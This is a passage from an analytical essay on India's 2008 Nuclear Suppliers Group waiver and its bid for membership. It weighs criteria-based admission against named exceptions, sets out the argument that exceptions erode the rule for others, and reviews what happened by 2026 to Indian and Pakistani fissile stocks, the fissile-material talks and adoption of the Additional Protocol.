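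| Support disarmament and the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
| Join a consensus to admit another state from outside the NPT | Yes, as a promise | Yes, as a promise |

On paper, Pakistan could have met all nine criteria, though it would have needed to negotiate with the IAEA for some time. The draft did not ask applicants to limit their weapons, but Israel would still have had trouble with the first two criteria because of its policy of silence.

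India had an advantage over both because it had already done most of what the draft required. The Arms Control Association complained, nearly correctly, that the draft required nothing of India beyond its 2008 commitments, and called it an "extremely low bar". A commitment to the group not to test would have been somewhat firmer than a voluntary moratorium, but the draft made no penalty automatic. A test would lead to consultations, which "can result" in suspended trade or expulsion, and a member that tested might be able to use the consensus rule to block its own expulsion. The draft also did not require applicants to sign the test-ban treaty, which every existing member had signed.

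Pakistan was also unhappy. A foreign ministry spokesman said on 28 December that his government had not seen the document, but that reports suggested it drew on India's 2008 exemption, which would be "clearly discriminatory", according to Arms Control Today's *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (2017). He still supported a criteria-based approach in principle. Pakistan had good reason to be suspicious, because India could have claimed at once that it qualified and entered first. Even if Pakistan had followed, it would have needed a separate exemption before it could import reactors under the group's rules.

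The ninth commitment addressed part of this problem. Without it, India could join and then veto Pakistan's application indefinitely. Hibbs reports that Grossi obtained India's agreement in principle not to do so. This commitment was the only part of the draft that gave Pakistan something a simple decision to admit India would not have.

### The bid in 2026

The members never agreed on the draft, and neither India nor Pakistan has been admitted to the group. CAPSS (2026), an Indian policy paper, cites continued opposition to India from China and some European states, the consensus rule, and India's position outside the NPT. The India Gazette reported that Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi in June 2026.

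India did join the other three groups that Obama had named. It entered the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological exports in 2018. These groups also decide by consensus (Bauer and Maletta, *The export control regimes*), but China belongs to none of them, which probably explains much of India's success. The NPT also matters less to their work than to nuclear trade. The missile group had decided early on that admitting members by transparent criteria would not be practical, and it had let in Brazil, South Korea and Ukraine on political grounds without making them give up their offensive missiles.

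### Choosing between the two forms

Several experts who opposed a special decision for India would have accepted criteria. In *Club Membership*, Krepon (2016), a co-founder of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, dismissed the idea that new members must belong to the NPT. He thought it mattered more whether a state's actions supported the treaty's aims. The Arms Control Association also objected to admitting India on the basis of "an exceptional political preference" instead of common benchmarks. Criteria are attractive because similar cases are judged the same way and an excluded government can see what it would have to change.

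Criteria give the favoured applicant a reason to take new steps only if they require something it has not already done. A requirement to sign the test-ban treaty would have given both India and Pakistan a reason to sign. Grossi's draft would have drawn new steps from Pakistan but almost none from India, the state most members meant to admit.

Criteria can also let in states the drafters did not have in mind. None of the nine commitments concerned an applicant's past exports, so Khan's sales would not have counted against Pakistan. A condition on past exports would have excluded Pakistan. But Pakistan could then have asked for a condition on past misuse of imports, much like the one Israel proposed in 2007, and that would have excluded India. Governments know which states each condition will exclude, and they negotiate accordingly.

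A named exception avoids this difficulty. The 2008 waiver gave no other holdout a claim to trade, and the suppliers could refuse Israel and Pakistan without showing that either had failed a test. But neither country could earn the same treatment by changing its conduct. Pakistan could have separated its facilities and accepted every inspection that India accepted, and still have had no right to buy a reactor. It got its reactors from China instead, so the group obtained none of the commitments it might have asked for in return.

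## The argument that exceptions weaken the rule for others

Most critics of the India deal relied on the same argument, though few of them set it out in full. It has four premises:

1. The holdout gets a benefit at a lower price than members paid for it.
2. Other governments notice, and they draw conclusions about the rule as well as about the holdout.
3. They respond by asking for the same treatment, refusing new duties or enforcing the rule less.
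4. The regime loses more through these responses than it gains from the holdout's contribution.

Erosion occurs when an exception leads other states to accept, follow or help enforce fewer of the rules. A government can expect some erosion and still favour an exception if the holdout contributes enough in return. Critics of the India deal doubted that India would contribute enough. In November 2005, four months after Bush and Singh announced their plan, a bipartisan group of proliferation experts and former officials warned the House of Representatives of "long-term unintentional damage" to the regime, according to *Experts' Advice on the India Nuclear Deal* (Dutto, 2005). In July 2008, Kimball and Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat who had presided over the 1995 conference that made the NPT permanent, argued similarly in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment. They thought the timing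 made the deal worse, because the treaty was already in jeopardy and diplomacy with North Korea and Iran was at a delicate stage.

### The price India paid

Squassoni (2008) complained in *Missed Opportunity*, published four days after the waiver, that the United States wanted to make India the first "legitimate" nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT, with many of the treaty's rights and none of its responsibilities. That is right about the treaty itself, which doesn't bind India, but it leaves out the inspections and export controls that India accepted by other routes. Even so, India accepted much lighter obligations in return for access to reactors than a member such as Japan, which has to open all its nuclear material to inspection and may not build a weapon.

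Defenders of the deal compared India with the nuclear-weapon states instead. Singh said in July 2005 that India would take on "the same responsibilities and practices" as other leading countries with advanced nuclear technology. Lisa Curtis argued in the Heritage Foundation's *Enhancing India's Role in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* (2010) that the deal held India to the standards expected of the treaty's nuclear-armed members. Those five states keep their arsenals and choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, so India looks much less favoured when compared with them.

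But India also accepted fewer constraints than the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. George Perkovich, a scholar of India's nuclear programme, pointed out in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* that the United States, Russia, France, Britain and, less certainly, China had all stopped producing bomb material, while India had not. All five had signed the test-ban treaty, although the United States and China had not ratified it, and the NPT obliges all five to negotiate towards disarmament.

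A more serious objection is that members' promises may never have gained them access to nuclear trade, if Fuhrmann is right that joining the NPT did not help states obtain it. This objection is strongest for the years before the suppliers adopted their 1992 rule. After that, governments that had accepted full inspection could reasonably think that access to reactors was part of what they had received in return. According to Perkovich, the deal made the states that had given up nuclear weapons feel that their virtue was worth less.

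### What other governments concluded

Japan had made support for the NPT central to its diplomacy and part of its postwar identity. Glosserman and Gill (2008) reported in *The nuclear deal with India* that strategists in Tokyo were dismayed that India could gain status after years of defying international opinion. Japan and India both wanted permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and the Japanese concluded that being "a good nuclear citizen" did not count for much. They also worried that Washington might settle for an ambiguous nuclear capability in Korea. Some asked in private whether the American promise to defend Japan was any firmer than the one to rid Korea of nuclear weapons.

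Europeans complained instead that the United States was asking them not to sell conventional arms to China while it offered nuclear technology to a country outside the nonproliferation regime. Perkovich wrote that officials and commentators in more than a dozen countries accused Washington of changing the rules to suit its own definitions of friends and foes. The 146 NPT members outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no vote on the waiver.

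Other governments clearly noticed the deal, but it is harder to say what they learned from it about the rule. India insisted that its case was unique because it had never signed the NPT and had developed its own nuclear technology. A state that has joined the treaty cannot make the first claim, and few states remain outside it. India also waited 34 years between its first test and the waiver. A government that took India as its model would have to expect decades of restricted trade, and would also need to be large enough for Washington to want it as a partner. Glosserman and Gill conceded that would-be proliferators might be showing only "hope masquerading as reason", but they thought that even false hope would encourage proliferation.

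A conversation from July 2008 suggests that India's uniqueness may not have mattered. A North Korean diplomat said that his country would not finish disarming until a nuclear plant promised to it in 1994 was running. Asked whether any American official had agreed to this, he replied, "You did it for India." The American answered that North Korea was not India. The diplomat didn't claim that it was. "You decided India was your friend," he said, "so you did what it wanted." He had concluded that the United States could set the rule aside for any country it chose, whether or not that country resembled India.

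Some of the deal's American supporters saw the rules in a similar way and found nothing wrong with that. Perkovich describes the deal as the result of a clash between two ways of thinking about nuclear order. People who focus on rules want every state to have the same obligations, with any difference in treatment justified by a balanced bargain. The officials behind the deal focused on the balance of power. They believed that universal rules failed to stop dangerous states and mostly constrained harmless ones like India, which they wanted as a counterweight to China. On these assumptions, it doesn't much matter if other governments lose faith in equal treatment, because equal treatment never kept dangerous states from getting the bomb.

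John Bolton and Robert Joseph, two conservative administration officials who worked on nonproliferation, privately objected that ceasing to enforce inadequate rules against India was the wrong way to fix them. Perkovich's own objection is that the United States cannot maintain the regime without Russia, China and the European Union, and that governments that had no part in setting the new terms will feel less responsible for upholding them.

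Supporters of an exception can also argue that it has changed the rule without weakening it. Leaders who want to depart from a norm often redefine it, because openly rejecting it would hurt them more. Curtis did something like this when she asked whether the suppliers' groups existed mainly to force states into the NPT or to limit the spread of weapons technology. If the second is their main purpose, trade with a careful exporter outside the treaty serves it. A redefined rule can constrain states as well as the old one did, but only if governments can tell what it now requires, and they could not learn that from a waiver that named only India.

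### How they might respond

Israel and Pakistan both asked for treatment like India's. Such requests do the regime little harm if the suppliers refuse them. A government needs no one's permission to reject a new duty or enforce an old one half-heartedly, so these responses could do more harm.

Perkovich gives one example of the effect the critics predicted. He reports that at least one state that hoped to develop an advanced nuclear programme put off adopting the Additional Protocol after Bush and Singh's announcement. Its leaders were dismayed that the United States, which called itself the steward of the nonproliferation rules, was rewarding a country that had rejected so many of them. However, Perkovich's source was a single conversation with an unnamed official, and he did not identify the state, so nobody can check whether its government would otherwise have adopted the protocol.

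On enforcement, he thought some governments, perhaps including China's, were using the Indian case to justify putting their economic interests first in dealings with Iran. He feared a concession to Iran would then be used to argue for another. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that the India deal made it harder for Washington to be strict with other countries in later nuclear cooperation agreements.

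This kind of evidence is weak because governments can cite a precedent to excuse what they already intended to do. Warburg notes that Iranian negotiators cited India's treatment when they resisted UN sanctions, but Iran would have resisted sanctions anyway. Similarly, a government that wants to keep trading with Iran will find another justification if it can't cite India. To show that the exception weakened the rule, critics need to identify a government that would have acted differently without it.

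The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives a reason to expect few such cases. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), she argues that American leadership built the nonproliferation regime and keeps it going. She examined how the United States tried to get Japan, Indonesia, Egypt, South Africa and Cuba to join the NPT, extend it or accept the Additional Protocol. Countries with close ties to the American-led order usually needed little persuasion, while others required personal appeals from the White House, material rewards or threats. Many governments complained that the regime was unfair, but Washington and its allies often won them over without making it fairer. If she is right, a government can resent the United States for bending the rule for India and still follow the rule when Washington asks it to.

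The reviewers of her book in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024) disagree about how far this goes. Gibbons also claims that the regime weakens when an American administration puts other goals ahead of nonproliferation. Nicholas Miller replies that she shows Nixon and Reagan pursuing laxer policies but does not show that the regime weakened as a result. He suggests checking whether other countries treated the regime differently after Reagan ignored Pakistan's programme, and whether NPT ratification slowed under Nixon and recovered under Ford or Carter. Kimball and Squassoni need the same kind of evidence, because leniency towards India does not in itself show that any other country did less.

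Another reviewer, Tom Sauer, counts seven successes for American influence among Gibbons's eleven cases and questions an eighth, Cuba's decision to join the NPT. In the other three, Washington failed to persuade Indonesia and Egypt in 1995, and later failed to persuade Egypt on the Additional Protocol. Egypt's main grievance about the regime is that Israel remains outside it. Two failures with one country prove little, but they are what we would expect if an exception made other states harder to persuade.

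Miller also thinks that much of what Gibbons calls persuasion was implicit coercion, including the pressure on Japan over its nuclear supplies. A government that joins under pressure hasn't shown that it finds the terms acceptable, and it may do less once the pressure eases. Gibbons expects charges of hypocrisy to do more damage as American power declines. Miller is not sure why, since American disarmament efforts played little part in earlier decisions to join. Past cases can't settle this disagreement, because the United States was a leading power in all of them.

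### The case for partial inclusion

Mohamed ElBaradei was head of the IAEA, which had to inspect whatever India agreed to open. He thought including India in part of the regime was better than leaving it out. He welcomed the deal on the day Bush and Singh announced it, before anyone knew how much of India's programme the IAEA would inspect. Perkovich criticises him for this because the early endorsement made it harder for other governments to demand stricter terms.

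Curtis made a practical case for inclusion, arguing that an export control group works better with a capable exporter as a partner than as a target. She pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had taken in France before France signed the NPT. She also observed that Indian officials had generally stopped criticising the treaty since the deal.

Ashley Tellis, one of the deal's architects, presented it as insurance. He argued that India had a good record on exports only because its governments had chosen to keep one, and that a future government could choose differently. An agreement with clear benefits and obligations, he said, would give India a reason to maintain that record. The deal's supporters answered that "virtue is not its own reward" when critics objected to rewarding India for behaving responsibly.

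However, India already did, or was already obliged to do, much of what it offered. The UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 required India, like every other state, to control its exports of weapons technology, and a 2005 Indian law already made unauthorised nuclear exports a crime. The extra inspections were new, but their value depends on how much bomb material India could still make in the reactors it kept exempt from inspection.

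Perkovich feared that the deal might even make India less restrained:

- Imported fuel for the civilian reactors could free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons.
- The formal separation of civilian and military plants gave the government a political justification for building new military plants to extract plutonium.
- If India tested again, the countries selling it reactors would have a commercial reason to oppose sanctions.

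Perkovich also dismissed the two governments' claim that India's support for a treaty banning the production of bomb material was one of the benefits, calling it "cynical even by standards of diplomacy". The Bush administration wanted the treaty without verification and India insisted on verification, so both knew it was years away at best.

Yet he did not oppose every exception. He thought the deal could have been a worthwhile step towards disarmament if India had signed the test-ban treaty and stopped making bomb material, and that non-nuclear members would then have had less reason to feel cheated. The deal's champions had ruled this out by persuading Bush to instruct his negotiators not to constrain India's arsenal. Squassoni thought approval was in some respects inevitable because of what the major suppliers stood to gain, but that the suppliers could have insisted on better terms. India's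 uranium shortage gave them leverage, though if they had used it, Singh might have lost either the deal or his government.

Not everyone who favoured closer relations with India wanted an exemption. Before the administration had told Congress which laws it wanted to change, a Heritage Foundation analysis offered lawmakers guidelines, the first of which was not to establish a special exemption for India.

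### Depth against breadth

The French precedent that Curtis cites also shows a drawback of inclusion, since French opposition kept comprehensive safeguards out of the group's first guidelines. Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between breadth (the number of states in an agreement) and depth (how much the agreement requires of them).

The best-known model of the trade-off comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, which deals with how agreements should admit new members. In a simplified version, eleven states share a sea, and each prefers a different limit on pollution. They vote on one limit for everybody, and the limit preferred by the middle state wins. That is the sixth-strictest state if all eleven take part, but the third-strictest if the five strictest form an agreement by themselves, which makes the limit much tighter. This suggests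 starting with a small group of committed states and admitting others only when they are ready to accept a strict standard.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) showed that this result depends on requiring the same limit for everybody. Many agreements set different limits, as the Kyoto Protocol did when it gave countries different targets for greenhouse gases. In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a separate limit for each participant. Every invited state must accept before the agreement takes effect, and each must be better off complying than cheating and taking the punishment.

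He works through an example with five states. If left alone, four would each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth would emit two. The table gives the emissions when the fifth state joins and when the others exclude it.

| | All five states agree | Fifth state excluded |
|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the agreement | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the other three willing states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth, reluctant state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
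| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The reluctant state gets easy terms and cuts its pollution by only a third. Yet the three ordinary members cut more when it joins than they would without it. Its cut makes the agreement more valuable to them, so the proposer can ask more of them before they would rather leave. Only the proposer cuts slightly less. This is the best theoretical support for partial inclusion, because it shows that easier terms for one state need not mean looser terms for the rest.

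Several of Gilligan's assumptions fit the Indian case poorly, though. The states in his model know one another's preferences exactly, so none can pretend to be more reluctant than it is. Real governments can, and an exception that rewards reluctance gives them a reason to. His states also care only about the amount of pollution, whereas the complaint from Tokyo was that India had got better terms. Finally, his states settle all the terms in one negotiation, but India received its waiver decades after most members had accepted their terms, when those members could no longer bargain for anything in exchange.

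A holdout's bargaining power also differs between Gilligan's pollution example and nuclear supply. A state outside a pollution agreement still gets cleaner water, and the reluctant state in the example would be better off if the others went ahead without it. Suppliers, however, can refuse to sell reactors to a state outside their rules. Gilligan expected his result to apply to benefits that members can withhold, but he did not model them. A holdout that needs such a benefit would probably have to concede more to get it than the reluctant state in his example does.

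A trade-off could also develop as an agreement grows, even if there was none when it began. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines this possibility in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), which both normally decide by consensus. Statistical estimates of trade between pairs of countries suggest that each body increased trade most when it had the fewest members, and that the effect faded as more countries joined. This doesn't prove that wider membership caused the decline, because late joiners may have had less to gain. Still, the pattern makes it risky to assume that a result about how agreements begin also holds for older ones.

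### A break-even condition

Simple arithmetic can show how much an exception could weaken the rule for others before it did more harm than good. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real regime.

Suppose that members hold a share *m* of the capability that a regime regulates, and that a holdout holds a share *h*. Under an exception, the holdout accepts a fraction *k* of the common terms, the obligations that every ordinary member accepts. The regime gains *hk*. If members respond by diluting their own obligations by a fraction *d*, the regime loses *md*. The exception pays only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that

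*d* < *hk* / *m*

Suppose members hold 60 per cent of the capability, the holdout 25 per cent, and other states outside the regime 15 per cent. If the holdout accepts 40 per cent of the common terms, the gain is equivalent to full coverage of 10 per cent of all capability (0.25 × 0.40). The exception is then worth having if members dilute their obligations by less than one-sixth on average (0.10 ÷ 0.60).

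The limit rises with the size of the holdout, which helps to explain why governments are more willing to make exceptions for large countries. It also depends on what would have happened without the exception. If the holdout would have kept half of its promises anyway, only the other half counts as a gain, and the limit falls to one-twelfth. If there was a chance *p* that continuing to refuse the exception would eventually have brought the holdout in on full terms, the gain shrinks to *h*(*k* − *p*). With the original figures, a 10 per cent chance lowers the limit from one-sixth to one-eighth. Hans Blix, in defending the India deal, in effect argued that *p* was zero.

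The formula also leaves out what the holdout does with its benefit, such as using imported fuel to free its own uranium for bombs. It counts all obligations equally, although a halt to producing bomb material would be worth far more than another promise about exports. It also leaves out further exceptions, which could help or harm the regime. If the states with the remaining 15 per cent joined on the same terms as the holdout, the limit would rise to just over a quarter. But if existing members demanded those terms as well, they would drop 60 per cent of their obligations, far above any of these limits.

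An average can also hide serious damage. If members with a third of the group's capability dropped half their obligations and the rest changed nothing, the formula would give the same loss as if every member had dropped a sixth. In a nuclear regime, one state that escapes inspection and builds a bomb may matter more than small lapses by everybody else. The holdout may also begin contributing at once, while erosion takes years to appear. By then the consensus rule may make it impossible to withdraw the exception.

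*d* is the hardest quantity to measure. Governments rarely say they are doing less because another country got better terms, and those that do may be making excuses. Estimating *d* means comparing what members did after an exception with what they would probably have done without it.

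## What happened after 2008

By October 2026 the waiver was eighteen years old, long enough to check most of the predictions about it. Supporters expected India to keep its promises, open more reactors to inspection and give American companies a large new market. Critics expected more bombs in India and Pakistan, and less cooperation from states that had accepted the common terms. Some of these predictions are easy to check, because a nuclear test or a withdrawal from the NPT is a public event, but it is much harder to tell whether the waiver caused the outcome.

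### India's promises

India has not tested a nuclear weapon since May 1998. There is little obvious reason to credit the waiver, because India had already gone ten years without testing before the waiver was granted, and only North Korea has tested since. The one moment of pressure to test again came in August 2009, when K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped run the 1998 tests, said that India's hydrogen bomb had performed far below the official claim and that India needed more tests. The government rejected his account. By then a test would have put new fuel contracts at risk, which may have made the decision easier, but nobody has shown that it did.

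India also met its schedule for opening reactors to inspection, and all 14 in the separation plan were under IAEA safeguards by the end of 2014. Eight of them were added because of the deal, since India had previously accepted inspection only of reactors it bought abroad. But the plan did not divide India's program neatly into safeguarded civilian and unsafeguarded military parts. A 2017 Harvard paper, reported by Dawn, noted that India's submission to the IAEA had three categories: safeguarded civilian, unsafeguarded civilian and military. More than five tonnes of separated plutonium stayed outside safeguards, along with the power reactors and breeders that the plan had excluded.

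India signed its Additional Protocol in 2009 and brought it into force in July 2014. The protocol mainly requires India to report its nuclear exports and does not give inspectors the right to visit undeclared places. Critics call it a weak version, according to the Arms Control Association's *US Saudi Agreement Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The narrow text makes some sense, because inspectors use such protocols to look for hidden nuclear material in states that have promised to have none, and India openly has some. India also kept its promise, since it had never said how much its protocol would contain.

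No Indian export network like Khan's has come to light. India matched its export control lists to those of the suppliers' groups, and three of the groups admitted it. India's export record was already good in 2008, so the waiver may have rewarded that record rather than improved it. Tellis argued that the deal would keep a less careful future government in line, but this can't be tested until India has such a government.

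### Uranium arrived, American reactors did not

India was short of uranium when it negotiated the deal. *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) estimated that India mined less than 300 tonnes a year, needed about 475, and was covering the gap from a stockpile that would run out by 2007. After the waiver, India bought uranium from Russia, France, Kazakhstan and Canada, among others. Its power reactors had run at roughly half their capacity in 2008–09, and within about four years they were running at around 80 per cent. Access to foreign uranium is the clearest benefit India got, since the 1992 rule had barred nearly all such sales.

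The deal produced far less reactor business than its supporters had predicted. Warburg reports that they had estimated potential American sales at up to $150 billion. A ten-year assessment in South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, found that American companies were doing very little nuclear work in India. Russia was the only foreign partner with a working plant there, built under a 1988 agreement. Nuclear power's share of Indian energy production was just over 3.5 per cent in 2017, barely higher than in 2002. The assessment still judged the deal a success for Washington, because the deal's main purpose was a closer strategic relationship, and military exercises, arms sales and high-level visits had all increased.

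Indian liability law was one obstacle to American reactor sales. In most countries the operator of a nuclear plant pays for an accident and the supplier is protected. Indian legislators remembered Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant controlled by an American company killed thousands of people in 1984, and refused to give suppliers that protection. Their Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 let an operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused an accident. It also left room for victims to sue under other laws. American companies would not take the risk, and India was also reluctant to pay their prices.

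In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act (Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India). An operator can now claim against a supplier only if their contract allows it or someone intended to cause the damage. The act also opened nuclear power to private companies. So India's own law held back American suppliers for fifteen years after the international barrier fell.

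Perkovich feared that countries selling to India would resist sanctions if India tested another nuclear weapon. So far, Russia and several uranium exporters have a commercial reason to do so, but the United States has little.

### Did imported fuel free uranium for bombs?

The critics' most specific prediction concerned fungibility, meaning that one supply of uranium can replace another. India can gain militarily from imported uranium by burning it in civilian reactors and sending its own uranium, which inspectors don't track, to military ones. K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, recommended this in the Times of India in December 2005. Jaffer (2019) makes the same point as a complaint in *Indo-US Civil Nuclear Deal*, a paper from an Islamabad institute.

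The four physicists worked out how much plutonium India might gain:

1. Reactors running on Indian uranium, including five under construction, would soon need about 615 tonnes a year.
2. As India put reactors under safeguards and fuelled them with imports, that need would fall to about 380 tonnes.
3. A proposed mine at Nalgonda could raise domestic production to 450–500 tonnes, leaving 70–120 tonnes to spare.
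4. India could load the spare uranium into one of its uninspected power reactors and remove it early. Briefly irradiated fuel contains about 0.9 kg of weapon-grade plutonium per tonne, so the surplus would yield 60–100 kg a year.

The reactor could make enough plutonium for 12 to 20 bombs a year, at an assumed 5 kg per warhead. India was then making about 30 kg a year in two dedicated military reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva. The scheme had practical limits, because the reactor's refuelling machine would have to work seven times as fast as normal.

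In a July 2006 draft of the study, Mian and colleagues gave a more alarming estimate, that the deal would let India raise its plutonium output from about seven weapons' worth a year to 40 or 50. Most of the increase came from a fast breeder reactor then under construction. The published article dropped the claim because India would have kept the breeder away from inspectors with or without the deal, and it attributed only the 60–100 kg directly to the deal. The published figures also partly favour the deal, since opening more reactors to inspection would cut India's annual output of uninspected reactor-grade plutonium by about 40 per cent. Reactor-grade plutonium can be made into a bomb, though less easily than weapon-grade plutonium.

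Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170. The latest estimate of India's weapon-grade plutonium comes from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, and is reported in The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). The figure for enriched uranium comes from the panel's profile of India in *Countries*. The table compares these figures with those in the 2006 study. Where no recent figure was available, it gives the date of the older one.

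| | In the 2006 study | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Indian warheads | 40–50 | 190 (January 2026) |
| Indian weapon-grade plutonium | 500 kg | 730 kg, give or take 170 kg (start of 2026) |
| Indian highly enriched uranium, mainly for submarines | 460–700 kg | 5,700 kg, give or take 2,000 kg (start of 2024) |
| Pakistani warheads | 24–48 (as of 2001) | 170 (January 2026) |
| Pakistani highly enriched uranium | 1,300 kg | 3,100 kg (end of 2014) |
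| Pakistani weapon-grade plutonium | 92 kg | 190 kg (end of 2014) |

India's arsenal has grown steadily, from an estimated 80–100 warheads (Kristensen and Norris 2012, in *New Nuclear Notebook*) to about 172 (Federation of American Scientists 2024). Its plutonium stock has grown much more slowly, which suggests that India has mostly been turning existing material into weapons. On the 2006 assumptions, CIRUS and Dhruva alone would have brought the stock to between 930 and 1,030 kg by now. The current estimate is lower, perhaps because Dhruva ran less than the physicists assumed. The estimate also includes nothing like the additional 650 to 1,100 kg that India would have produced if it had been making 60–100 kg a year in a power reactor since the end of 2014.

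The estimate can't rule out secret production in one of the eight uninspected power reactors either, because it leaves those reactors out. The panel attributes all of India's weapon-grade plutonium to Dhruva and CIRUS, which closed in 2010. The warhead figures also don't quite match the plutonium estimate. At the newer assumption of 4 kg each, 190 warheads would need 760 kg, slightly more than the central estimate of everything India has made. Yet The Week reports that India has probably not put its whole stock into weapons. Either India has more plutonium than the central estimate, uses less in each warhead, or has fewer warheads than analysts think.

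A better argument against the fungibility claim is that uranium probably did not limit India's arsenal. In 2006 the CIRUS and Dhruva reactors used only about 35 tonnes a year. Tellis argued at the time that if uranium ran short, India could generate less electricity and keep the bomb programme supplied. The Week also reports that India is unlikely to build many more warheads than its missiles, aircraft and submarines can carry. If launchers set the limit, more uranium makes little difference. Critics can reply that power cuts are unpopular, and that imports spared Indian governments from choosing between electricity and weapons. That is true, but it means the waiver eased pressure on the military programme rather than causing its growth.

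The claim is somewhat stronger if it covers military uses other than bombs. By these estimates, India's stock of highly enriched uranium, which analysts think it makes mainly for submarine reactors, has grown roughly tenfold. Producing five more tonnes at 30 per cent enrichment would take roughly 370 tonnes of natural uranium, or about 20 tonnes a year since 2006. India could probably have found that much without imports, though imports made it easier to spare.

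The highest estimates of India's weapons material deserve less weight. In 2016 the Carnegie Endowment examined an estimate, reported in Dawn, that India had material for 2,000 warheads. That figure included plutonium still in spent fuel, which India would have to separate before using it in weapons, and its separation plants have often worked poorly. India does have about 10 tonnes of separated reactor-grade plutonium outside safeguards, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, which treats this stock as a reserve for breeder reactors.

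The physicists expected the first of those breeders in 2010 and thought it could make about 130 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, more than four times India's output at the time. It was about sixteen years late. South Asian Voices (2026) reported in June 2026 that it had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. If India uses it for weapons, its arsenal could grow much faster, though not because of the waiver. The American negotiators could perhaps have insisted on inspecting the reactor, but they did not.

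The main rival explanation for India's build-up is that India is responding to China. Kristensen and Korda note that over the past decade India has put more resources into longer-range weapons that appear to be aimed at China, whose arsenal has reached about 620 warheads.

### Pakistan's response

In April 2006 the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, chaired by Musharraf, declared that the deal would let India make large amounts of bomb material in uninspected reactors and that Pakistan would respond by maintaining its own deterrent. By the end of 2014 Pakistan's stock of highly enriched uranium had more than doubled. But satellite images published in July 2006 showed a second plutonium reactor that Pakistan had begun building several years earlier, before Bush and Singh announced the deal. After ten years, South Asian Voices concluded that the arms race had not developed to the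 extent critics expected.

Better evidence comes from the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a body of 65 states that decides by consensus, where governments meant to negotiate a ban on producing bomb material. Pakistan joined a consensus to begin negotiations in May 2009, but then obstructed the start of work, and since 2010 it has refused to let negotiations open on the agreed terms. Its diplomats argue that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stocks, and that the 2008 waiver allowed India to build those stocks up further. They want the treaty to cover existing material as well.

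Pakistan was already behind, so it had a reason to dislike a freeze before anyone proposed a waiver. Yet it had accepted a mandate for the talks in 1995. Mian and colleagues record that in 2006 its ambassador in Washington, Jahangir Karamat, a former army chief, was still saying Pakistan would gladly take part if the United States helped arrange a moratorium on production or testing. Pakistan's later refusal fits the critics' prediction, and its diplomats cite the waiver. The timing fits less well, because Pakistan joined the 2009 consensus eight months after the waiver. The conference had also failed to negotiate anything for over a decade before that. The waiver probably hardened Pakistan's position, but the talks might have failed to produce a treaty even if Pakistan had been more flexible.

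### What other members of the treaty did

No state has withdrawn from the NPT since North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iran has threatened to leave several times, most seriously during Israel's attacks in June 2025, when its foreign ministry said parliament was preparing a withdrawal bill. It was still a member when the review conference met in May 2026. Saudi leaders have said since 2018 that they would match an Iranian bomb. Both governments cite threats in their own region, not India. The three review conferences that have failed since 2008 did so because of disputes over the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran, not because of India.

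Adoption of the Additional Protocol is a better measure of governments' attitudes to the treaty than withdrawal, because a government can resent the treaty for decades without leaving it. The protocol is voluntary for NPT members and requires them to accept closer inspection. According to the Arms Control Association, about 88 states had one in force at the end of 2008, and 144 do now. So more than 50 governments took on this duty after seeing India's terms.

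The pace fell from about eight states a year before the waiver to little more than three a year afterwards. Most of the willing governments, including nearly all of the European Union, had already joined by 2008, so the slowdown is not clear evidence of erosion, though critics might read it that way. Some of the remaining states had long-standing objections, such as Egypt's grievance over Israel. Brazil's national defence strategy, published three months after the waiver, ruled out any additions to the country's NPT obligations until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. It did not cite the waiver, which Brazil had supported, as a reason.

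Some non-aligned governments complained of a double standard over India, as Warburg notes. At the 2010 review conference, non-aligned states resisted making the protocol a condition of nuclear supply, and the final document only encouraged governments to adopt it. But their resistance predated the India deal. In February 2004, President Bush had proposed that suppliers sell civilian nuclear equipment only to states that had signed the protocol. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had not agreed to this when Bush made his offer to Singh, and in 2011 it adopted the condition only for enrichment and reprocessing.

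Iran's negotiators cited India's treatment in their arguments, but Iran's later conduct responded to other pressures. In 2015 Iran accepted the Additional Protocol and strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It suspended the protocol in 2021, three years after President Trump abandoned the agreement. The India deal may have helped enforcement a little. India voted against Iran at the IAEA in 2005, and many Indians thought their government did so to please Washington.

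The waiver most clearly changed other members' export policies. Australia had sold uranium only to countries inside the NPT. In December 2011 the Labor Party dropped that rule for India at the urging of its leader, Prime Minister Julia Gillard, who argued that the American agreement had already ended the international ban in practice. Australia and India signed a supply agreement in 2014. Japan signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India in November 2016, its first with a state outside the treaty.

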